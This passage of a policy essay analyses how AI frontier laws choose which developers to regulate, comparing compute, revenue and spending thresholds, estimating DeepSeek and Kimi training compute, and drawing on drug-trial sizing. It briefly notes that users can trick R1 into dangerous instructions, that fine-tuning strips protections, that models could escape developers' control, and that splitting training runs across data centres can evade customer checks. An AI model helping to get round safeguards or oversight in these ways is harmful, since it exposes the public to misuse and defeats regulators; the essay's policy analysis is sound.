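The bill lets the Department of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The department must review them at least every two years and consider, among other things, improvements in algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP became able to help build weapons, the department could note this in its review, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its threshold and designate individual models below it.

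The states could not easily fill the gap either, because the bill bars them from enforcing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. It defines "artificial intelligence developer" here as anyone who builds or trains an AI model, with no compute threshold. A company that trained a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have no duties under the federal bill, and a state could not require an audit for catastrophic risk. States would keep other powers, including over child safety, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. If Congress wants to replace the state laws, it would make more sense to limit the ban to the models that the federal rules cover, or to let the department lower the thresholds.

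LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees on 23 July. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus. By then, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not say when the committee would vote on a bipartisan AI proposal and suggested that it might not be until the following year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

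### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic (2026) published a proposed framework in June that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the European one and a tenth of the one in the American laws. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may later require less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense.

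Because of the word "or", Anthropic's framework would cover a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing. The same laboratory would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier because it would fail the revenue condition, and SB 53's main duties would not apply to it either. It could afford an audit, and its models could be stolen or escape its control even if it had no customers.

Under the framework, developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish an overall risk report at least every six months. They would also publish test results when releasing a model that was materially more capable than their earlier ones in any of the four areas, or had weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Like the EU's Code of Practice, the framework focuses most on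 models that can do something new. An independent evaluator would examine the models and review the risk report.

Anthropic does not say how many hours the evaluator should spend, but under one of its enforcement options, a government agency could act against a developer whose evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" to do the job properly. The remedies include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem. That would give a developer some reason not to choose the quickest evaluator. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs in an essay the same month and argued that frontier models should have to pass rigorous testing or be kept off the market.

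In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It, too, would require outside evaluators, but they could certify their own qualifications, without a licence or official standards. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

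Bullock's criticism is relevant to how much testing gets done. If developers choose their own evaluators and nobody sets a minimum, an evaluator who asks for 500 hours of work will tend to lose the contract to one who asks for 50. Anthropic had warned against this "evaluator shopping" in its June framework and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

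The draft also required the Department of Commerce to go to federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that it would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Court enforcement was a smaller change than the loss of standards for evaluators, because the June framework had already included it as an option. Hashim did see improvements over the FRONTIER Act in company security and in the handling of containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part that overrides state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

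In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Evaluators who are there all year can follow a model through training and internal use, whereas a test before release may come too late to catch problems at those stages. Embedding them would also be expensive for a small company, which brings back the question of who should have to pay.

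### What company size measures

The best-known case for regulating by company is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They propose applying frontier rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year, instead of basing the rules on each model's properties. A regulator can learn little from a model's compute about how well the company protects the model from theft, what the company lets it do internally, or what engineers will add next month. These depend on the company, so it makes sense to examine the company as a whole.

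Company size is also a practical trigger because a developer knows its revenue and spending before training starts, and both appear in its accounts. The FRONTIER Act also counts the figures of companies under common control, so a large company could not avoid the rules by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. Size is also a rough measure of ability to pay. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defended its tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). American bank rules similarly grow stricter with a bank's size.

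But size is a poor measure of danger. Imagine that three companies train equally capable models:

- The first uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and over three years has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, it gets a licensed verifier.
- The second uses the same compute but has earned $10 million and spent $800 million. It has to publish a report and disclose incidents.
- The third has better algorithms and uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP. It has no duties at all, even if it is as rich as the first.

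Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would find all three models equally useful. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it defended the bill's exemptions for startups partly because small companies are less likely to develop powerful models. This is a reasonable generalisation, and it explains why a combined trigger catches most of the important developers today. But it doesn't address the small companies that do develop powerful models, and Anthropic also worried that the law's 10^26 threshold might miss some powerful models.

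An earlier version of SB 53 dealt only weakly with such exceptions. If California's attorney general found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he or she had to report this to the legislature, but extending the law to those developers required a new statute. The legislature removed this reporting requirement from the bill. Executive Order 14409 and a bill by Senator Mark Warner avoid the problem by focusing on what models can do, specifically their hacking ability.

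A lawmaker could instead drop the compute threshold and rely on company size alone, which would cover the third company in the example if it were rich enough. But only the compute threshold protects startups from duties that have no size condition. Without it, the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier would require a report from anyone who released a general-purpose model, including a three-person startup with a small open-weight model. Using capability as the first filter would also burden startups.

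Michigan's H.B. 4668 shows that the level of a spending threshold matters as much as the choice of measure. The bill sets no FLOP threshold. According to CSIS, it would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on computing for all its models in the previous year. A well-funded startup could exceed both amounts and would then need an independent evaluation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year would exempt most startups, but also more of the companies that might build something dangerous cheaply.

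Critics also make the opposite complaint, that rules of this kind protect incumbents. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture" and damaging startups. The economic argument is that compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a yearly audit cost $2 million, it would take 12 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $17 million a year and 0.1 per cent for one earning $2 billion. But a company in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier has also spent at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add only 0.6 per cent to that. Startups below the tier would not have to pay for an audit, which if anything gives them an advantage over incumbents.

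The charge is stronger when applied to who writes the rules. Few companies can build frontier models, and CSIS notes that largely the same ones, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, have advised lawmakers on the various American and European rules. The strictest state proposals failed, while the ones that became law mostly resemble what the leading companies were already doing. Such laws add little to those companies' expenses and do little to make them test more than they would have chosen to.

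## DeepSeek-R1 and models that do more with less training compute

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well in mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest publicly available models. Training R1 took roughly a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of the usual American threshold. A regulator relying on either threshold would have had no reason to ask for a test unless the European Commission had singled the model out.

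### How much compute R1 used

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3, an ordinary language model from December 2024. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The usual formula gives:

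6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware figures are consistent with this. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly a third of its top speed at ordinary precision. DeepSeek estimated that V3's full training cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

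Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), or about 5 per cent of V3's total. If the chips did as much computation per hour as they did for V3, the two stages together took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The second stage would have had to be almost forty times larger for R1 to cross the European threshold.

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 | o1 |
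|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China. Test conditions may therefore have differed, and the smallest gaps in the table mean little. But a week after its release, R1 also tied with o1 and a Google model for first place in a ranking adjusted for style on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

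OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell whether R1 used less, or how much less. The comparison still shows that a model far below both thresholds could match a leading one at reasoning. R1 scored 17 points lower than o1 at recalling facts. Factual recall probably depends more on scale than reasoning does, and it matters for some dangers, such as help with weapons, though a model with a search engine can look up many facts.

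R1's developers, Guo and colleagues, warn that users can trick it into giving dangerous instructions, and that its better reasoning makes those instructions more workable. They add that anyone can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its protections. DeepSeek's own service has a separate filter for risky conversations, but people who download the model can run it without that filter.

### Open-weight models in 2026

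DeepSeek released two successors in April 2026. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the figures needed to estimate their pre-training compute. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter less than V3.

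DeepSeek reported that V4-Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests but had less factual knowledge than V4-Pro. It judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the best models of the time. V4-Flash, the smaller model, therefore shows the same pattern as R1, more than a year later and with less compute.

Before any later training, V4-Pro's training compute is 3 per cent below the European threshold. If its later training took the same share of compute as R1's, its total would be about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The formula also leaves out some of the compute used to process long texts. Whether the EU's testing duties apply to V4-Pro could therefore depend on how its compute is counted, which has almost nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 gives neither the compute nor the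 number of training tokens.

Moonshot AI, the other prominent Chinese open-weight developer, has moved towards larger runs. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor, released in July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. Moonshot said Kimi K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called the most advanced widely available model at the time.

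Moonshot has not disclosed how much text K3 trained on, as NVIDIA's page for the model confirms. It would have crossed 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, barely more than K2 used, so it is very probably over the European threshold. Reaching 10^26 in pre-training would have taken 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro used, so the American laws probably don't cover it. Outsiders' estimates of such models can also be far off. Before the model card gave the real figure, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* put K3's active parameters at 50 billion, which would have halved any estimate of its compute.

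### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. They remove duplicates and poor text from the training data, or redesign the network so that less of it works on each token. One change in K3's architecture gives the same performance with 20 per cent less training compute, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains. (Cheaper arithmetic is a different matter. DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers, which lowers the cost of each operation but not the number of operations.)

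Estimates of how fast these gains accumulate vary, partly because the gains differ from task to task. DeepSeek's own models give only a lower bound. After pre-training alone, V4-Flash beat V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks, despite using less pre-training compute than the original V3 had 16 months earlier. It is reasonable to assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, but only as a working assumption.

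A raw count of operations doesn't capture better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler see promise in effective compute, which adjusts the count so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, V4-Flash's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with the algorithms available when V3 was released, which would put it over the European threshold.

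The multiplier is hard to set. An industry-wide average would have the same effect as lowering the threshold for everyone each year, and it would be too low for the developer with the best secret methods. A separate multiplier for each developer would be fairer, but calculating it would mean comparing what the developer's models can do with what older methods achieve at the same compute, which is largely a capability evaluation.

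### Reinforcement learning after the main run

Most of R1's advantage over V3 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek first tried this on V3's base model alone, to make an experimental version called R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. In mathematics, a program checked the final result, and in coding it ran the submitted code. Each answer then got a score relative to the rest of its group:

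score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The right answers then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. No human showed it how to reason. Over 10,400 steps, with 512 answers in each, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, which grew longer and included more checking and backtracking. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

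The additional training that produced R1-Zero used 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of what V3 had needed. Counting rules can include such training, as the EU's do. But even a complete count would have risen by only a few per cent, while R1-Zero's performance in mathematics improved fivefold. The count will become more informative if developers spend a larger share of their compute at this stage.

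It also gets harder to decide what to include in a model's total training compute. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one final model to imitate them all. The specialists' training clearly contributed to the final model's ability, even though it never changed that model's parameters. A regulator would have to specify whether that training counts, and the decision could determine whether V4-Pro falls above or below the threshold.

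Guo and colleagues' early experiments give some support to compute thresholds. They first tried reinforcement learning on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement. It worked well only on larger models, so a strong base model, and the compute to train it, may be a precondition. But the minimum size isn't fixed. In another of the team's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME after reinforcement learning, while the ordinary instruction-following version of that model scored 7.9 per cent.

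### More computing time per answer

A finished model can also do better if it uses more computation per answer. R1 generates thousands of tokens on hard problems. When DeepSeek had it attempt each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent. The same method raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model without R1's training in reasoning, only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent.

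*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the training compute threshold could become as powerful as those above it if it were given more compute at inference. But it also argues that these gains are likely to plateau. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it.

Adding the computation R1 uses to answer a question to the training total would barely change that total. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from R1 takes about 7 × 10^14 operations. Even 64 such answers take only about one seventy-millionth of V3's training compute. A regulator could instead count the computation used for all users' answers, which would reach 10^25 operations after about 14 billion answers of this length. But that total would measure deployment reach,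 since it depends on how much people use the model.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* identifies the underlying problem, which is that such a threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. It raises the possibility of a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26. That might work if the lower one applied only to models trained to reason at length, since they gain the most from extra time. Otherwise, the issue is best handled in the test itself, where testers can give the model as much computation per task as a determined misuser could afford.

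### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open-weight models from other companies on 800,000 examples generated with R1. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0 per cent. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent, three times GPT-4o's result.

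No example was longer than 32,768 tokens, and the student went through the set at most three times, so the extra training for the 32-billion-parameter student took at most about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.15 per cent of the European threshold. Most of the computation behind the student's new ability had gone into the teacher.

A rule for counting compute can capture this if it adds the teacher model's training compute to the student's. The Commission uses a similar method to determine whether a model is general-purpose. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the total for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the original model and the compute used for distillation. The rule is workable when a company distils its own model, because it knows both numbers.

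Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total is much less workable when the teacher belongs to another developer. The student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher used, and may prefer not to admit where the examples came from. Counting only the compute used to generate the examples would leave out nearly all of the compute used to train the teacher. But counting all of it for every model trained on the teacher's output would cover too many models, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. DeepSeek says that V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it had collected unintentionally from ordinary web pages. A rule would need to distinguish deliberate distillation from accidental collection, and the regulator would have trouble proving which had happened.

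### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also split one training run between several data centres, which makes the run's full size harder to detect. If a run of 10^26 FLOP were divided equally among twenty cloud companies, each would see a run of only 5 × 10^24. Splitting the run doesn't make the model more capable for its compute, and the total counted under the law stays the same wherever the chips are.

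Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written when o1 first appeared, discusses proposals to make data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. It argues that a developer could evade these checks by splitting a training run across data centres and keeping each piece below the published threshold. The essay concedes that the engineering is difficult, because the sites must keep exchanging updates to billions of parameters and the speed of light limits how quickly they can do so. It was also unclear then whether a run could span data centres with different owners.

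Large companies have an innocent reason to solve these problems, since it is easier to find two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one place. These companies are also easy to identify and can report their totals. A regulator concerned about other developers would need cloud companies to combine their records for each customer, which none of the thresholds provides for by itself.

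### The critics' case

Sara Hooker, then head of AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Hooker argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) and concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the argument for policymakers. It says that thresholds work well where the measure has a clear, direct relationship with harm, as birth weight does in medicine. It argues that compute has no such relationship, because data, architecture and later training also determine what a model can do, and because harm depends partly on the setting in which people use it. As evidence, the primer lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which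 beat Falcon with 180 billion.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares models by parameter count, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 0.67 trillion. Cohere also had an interest in the matter, and two of the efficient small models it cited were its own.

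Hooker was wrong to predict in the primer that hardly any existing model would meet the thresholds and that regulators would therefore overlook present dangers. In the month the primer came out, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly four times the compute set by the European threshold. By the following April, about 30 models were over that threshold, by Kumar and Manning's count. The primer's central claim has held up much better. R1 appeared six months after the primer, and it owed its strength to the kind of later-stage training that Hooker had said a compute threshold would undervalue.

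Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that while progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, regulators could watch a few rich companies and roughly predict what each new model would do. If progress comes from elsewhere, more companies can reach the frontier by more routes, and regulators can no longer rely on knowing who they are. Caputo also suspected that pre-training was running out of useful text. That concern now looks overstated, since DeepSeek more than doubled its training data and nearly tripled its compute between V3 and V4-Pro. Developers are using the new methods on top of larger runs, so compute still gives some indication of which developers lead, but less of which are close behind.

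### Can the threshold be repaired?

Defenders of compute thresholds have three main replies. One is to count the compute used in every stage of training. This would matter for V4-Pro, but R1 would still have been at about a third of the European threshold.

Another option is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Suppose that some dangerous ability needs 10^25 FLOP today and that the compute needed falls threefold a year. A threshold fixed at 10^25 starts to fail at once, because after a month the ability needs only 9.1 × 10^24. A fixed threshold lasts longer only if the regulator sets it below the compute needed today. The time gained, in years, is log(margin) ÷ log(yearly fall), where the margin is the compute needed today divided by the threshold, and the yearly fall is 3 in this example.

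| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold 3 times lower lasts | Threshold 10 times lower lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 8 months | 1.4 years |

So even a tenfold margin lasts only about two years, roughly the time it takes to pass a law and bring it into force.

A regulator could instead lower the threshold threefold every year, though under the FRONTIER Act the Department of Commerce could only raise it. Starting from 10^25, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, the same as V3's total, and to 1.1 × 10^24 after two. After 4.2 years it would reach 10^23, the Commission's mark for treating a model as general-purpose. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes that level as quite typical for models trained on large amounts of data. The duties meant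 for the few most advanced models would then apply to nearly every general-purpose model.

Based on Heim and Koessler's cost estimate, a training run of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000 at 2024 prices, and less on newer chips. A university department could afford that, but not a team of evaluators for 20 business days. Lowering a compute threshold as an ability takes less compute to reach would therefore remove one of the threshold's main attractions, which is that it exempts small developers.

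The remaining reply is to use compute only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue that capability thresholds supplement compute thresholds, so they call the dispute over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided". The Commission takes a similar position. According to Slaughter and May, it concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable one for now.

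This is the best of the three replies, but it only works if the compute filter lets the right models through, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have excluded R1. The threshold can be much lower if the next stage is a short set of standard tests, with a full evaluation only for models that score close to the frontier. With a threshold of 10^24, R1 and V4-Flash would both have reached the full evaluation because of their reasoning scores. If Kumar and Manning's pattern holds at that scale, lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 would add around 15 prominent models a year, along with an unknown number of obscure ones. Distilled models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would still be exempt, unless their teacher's compute counted toward their own.

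## How drug regulators decide how many patients to test

Drug regulators decide how many patients a drug must be tested on mainly by how small a benefit the trials have to detect and how rare a harm they have to rule out, and to a lesser extent by how many people will take the drug. A company that spends $2 billion developing a drug does not have to test it on more patients than one that spends $200 million. Development cost is the nearest thing in medicine to training compute, since both measure what went into a product and neither directly shows what it will do. Drugs with large trials do tend to cost more to develop, but largely because trials are expensive.

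### Detecting a benefit

The size of most drug trials depends on how many patients the company needs to prove that its drug works. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, reviewed 200 medicines that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010. They concluded that the need to show a benefit mainly, and perhaps entirely, determined how many patients took part.

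The company chooses the smallest improvement that would matter to patients. It then works out how many patients it needs for a good chance, usually 80 or 90 per cent, of telling that improvement apart from luck. With two equal groups, an 80 per cent chance and the usual 5 per cent standard of significance, the formula is roughly:

patients per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ difference²

If about half of patients recover without the treatment, the variance is about 0.25. A trial then needs about 400 patients per group to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 50 to 60 per cent, 1,600 to detect a rise to 55 per cent, and 40,000 to detect a rise to 51 per cent. This is why *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, warns that very small differences need enormous trials.

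### Ruling out a harm

Suppose that n patients take a drug and none of them has a particular bad reaction. If the true rate of the reaction is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. If a harm never occurs in n patients, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out only death rates above about 3 per cent.

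The rule also helps to explain the main international guideline on how many patients should try a drug before approval. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on this guideline, known as ICH E1, in the 1990s. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that don't threaten their lives. The version in the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets these numbers:

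| Patients | Time on the drug | Highest rate still possible if the harm never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Any | 0.2% |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1% to 0.5% |
| 100 | One year | 3% |

The guideline gives the figure of 3 per cent for 100 patients. It says that the number of patients to follow for a year is largely a matter of judgement, and that trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

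Regulators can depart from these numbers. They may want more patients if evidence from animal studies or related drugs suggests a harm that develops late, or if healthy people will take the drug and only a few of them will benefit. They may accept fewer if few people have the disease. When the guideline came out, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to keep monitoring drugs after approval.

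About 80 per cent of the medicines for long-term use in Duijnhoven and colleagues' review had been tested on as many patients as the guideline called for. The reviewers still thought the six-month and one-year figures were far too low, and suggested following 1,000 to 1,500 patients long term. But they accepted that much larger trials would delay new medicines, and that some harms would not show up in any practical trial before approval.

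Duijnhoven and colleagues give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that a 2007 analysis linked to heart attacks. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison group had a heart attack, and the drug seemed to raise the odds by 43 per cent, or roughly one extra heart attack for every 650 patients. If heart attacks never occurred without the drug, a trial of 2,000 people taking it would have had about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. But the researchers calculated that a trial would have needed about 60,000 patients to detect the increase, because heart attacks are common even without the drug. The rule of three therefore describes the best case, in which the harm hardly ever occurs without the drug.

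### Two rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the late 1990s it killed about 600,000 young children a year worldwide, but only about 20 of them in the United States. RotaShield, from the drug company Wyeth, became the first American vaccine against it in August 1998.

Before RotaShield was approved, a few infants in trials of it and similar vaccines developed intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel folds into another. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 others. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. RotaShield's package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it.

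By July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after about 1.5 million doses. Chance alone would have produced 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, so the total was not alarming in itself, but people report only some cases. Early data from Minnesota and northern California also showed rates of around 300 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, about six times the usual rate. The CDC recommended pausing vaccination and began larger investigations. According to the CDC's history, *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the investigations found one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October.

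The trials had been too small to reveal a risk of that size. Even if none of the 10,054 infants had developed the condition, the rule of three would have ruled out only rates above 3 in 10,000. At the rate the CDC later found, the vaccine would have caused one or two cases among them, on top of the two or so expected without it.

Merck was already testing its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it didn't have the same problem. Companies usually tested a new vaccine on 5,000 to 10,000 people before approval, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008). Merck planned to enrol at least 60,000 infants, then add groups of 10,000 until the results were clear enough, up to a total of 100,000. Even with 60,000 infants, it expected only about eight cases in the weeks after vaccination if the vaccine didn't raise the risk.

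An independent board learned whether each affected infant had received the vaccine, and could recommend stopping the trial as soon as cases among vaccinated infants exceeded a preset limit. In simulations, a harmless vaccine passed the trial 94 per cent of the time, and one as risky as RotaShield exceeded the board's limits 85 to 91 per cent of the time. Merck stopped enrolling at about 70,000 infants, whereas a fixed-size trial would have needed about 85,000.

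*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reported 6 cases of intussusception within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated infants, and 5 among 34,003 who received a placebo. The vaccine cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus by 94.5 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk of intussusception ran from 0.4 to 6.4, so even this trial could not rule out a moderate increase in risk.

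RotaTeq probably did slightly raise the risk of intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites later studies from several countries that found between one and six extra cases per 100,000 infants who received RotaTeq or a rival vaccine, Rotarix. At that rate, RotaTeq would have caused at most about two cases in Merck's trial. Pooling trials doesn't make such a small risk detectable either. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials with 200,594 infants and found 11 cases in the vaccine groups and 9 in the placebo groups within 31 days.

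Merck's trial of RotaTeq was so large because regulators now knew of a specific rare harm to look for. About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield before its approval, a fifth as many as received RotaTeq in Merck's trial alone. The number of future users doesn't explain this difference, because both vaccines were meant for healthy American infants in general. The equivalent for AI would be to require more testing of a model after a similar one had caused a serious incident, whatever the new model's training compute.

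Regulators have not demanded trials of that size from every later rotavirus vaccine. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that trials of newer vaccines included around 7,000 infants, so regulators must rely on monitoring after approval to find rare cases.

### Drugs for rare diseases

Some diseases have too few patients for a conventional trial. In Duijnhoven and colleagues' review, companies had tested the median drug for a rare disease on 438 people, compared with 1,708 for other drugs. If none of 438 people suffers a given harm, that harm could still affect as many as 1 in 146 patients.

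Trials for rare diseases are smaller partly because larger ones can be impractical. If only a few thousand people have a disease, a trial of 1,700 might take decades to fill, and some patients would die waiting for the results. Even when a larger trial is possible, there is a reason to accept more uncertainty, because a mistake will affect fewer people. Duijnhoven and colleagues' figures don't show how much each reason contributes. Rare diseases also tend to be serious, which makes patients and regulators more willing to accept risk.

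### Widening exposure in phases

Before a drug is approved, companies test it on larger groups of people in stages. In phase I, they give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase II, they test it on up to a few hundred patients to look for signs of benefit and common side effects. In phase III, they test it on hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators base their approval decision on these trials. Phase IV is the study of the drug after approval, when anyone with a prescription can take it.

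The rule of three shows why this order makes sense. These are round numbers for a drug that has not yet caused a particular harm:

| Phase | People who have taken the drug | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 10% |
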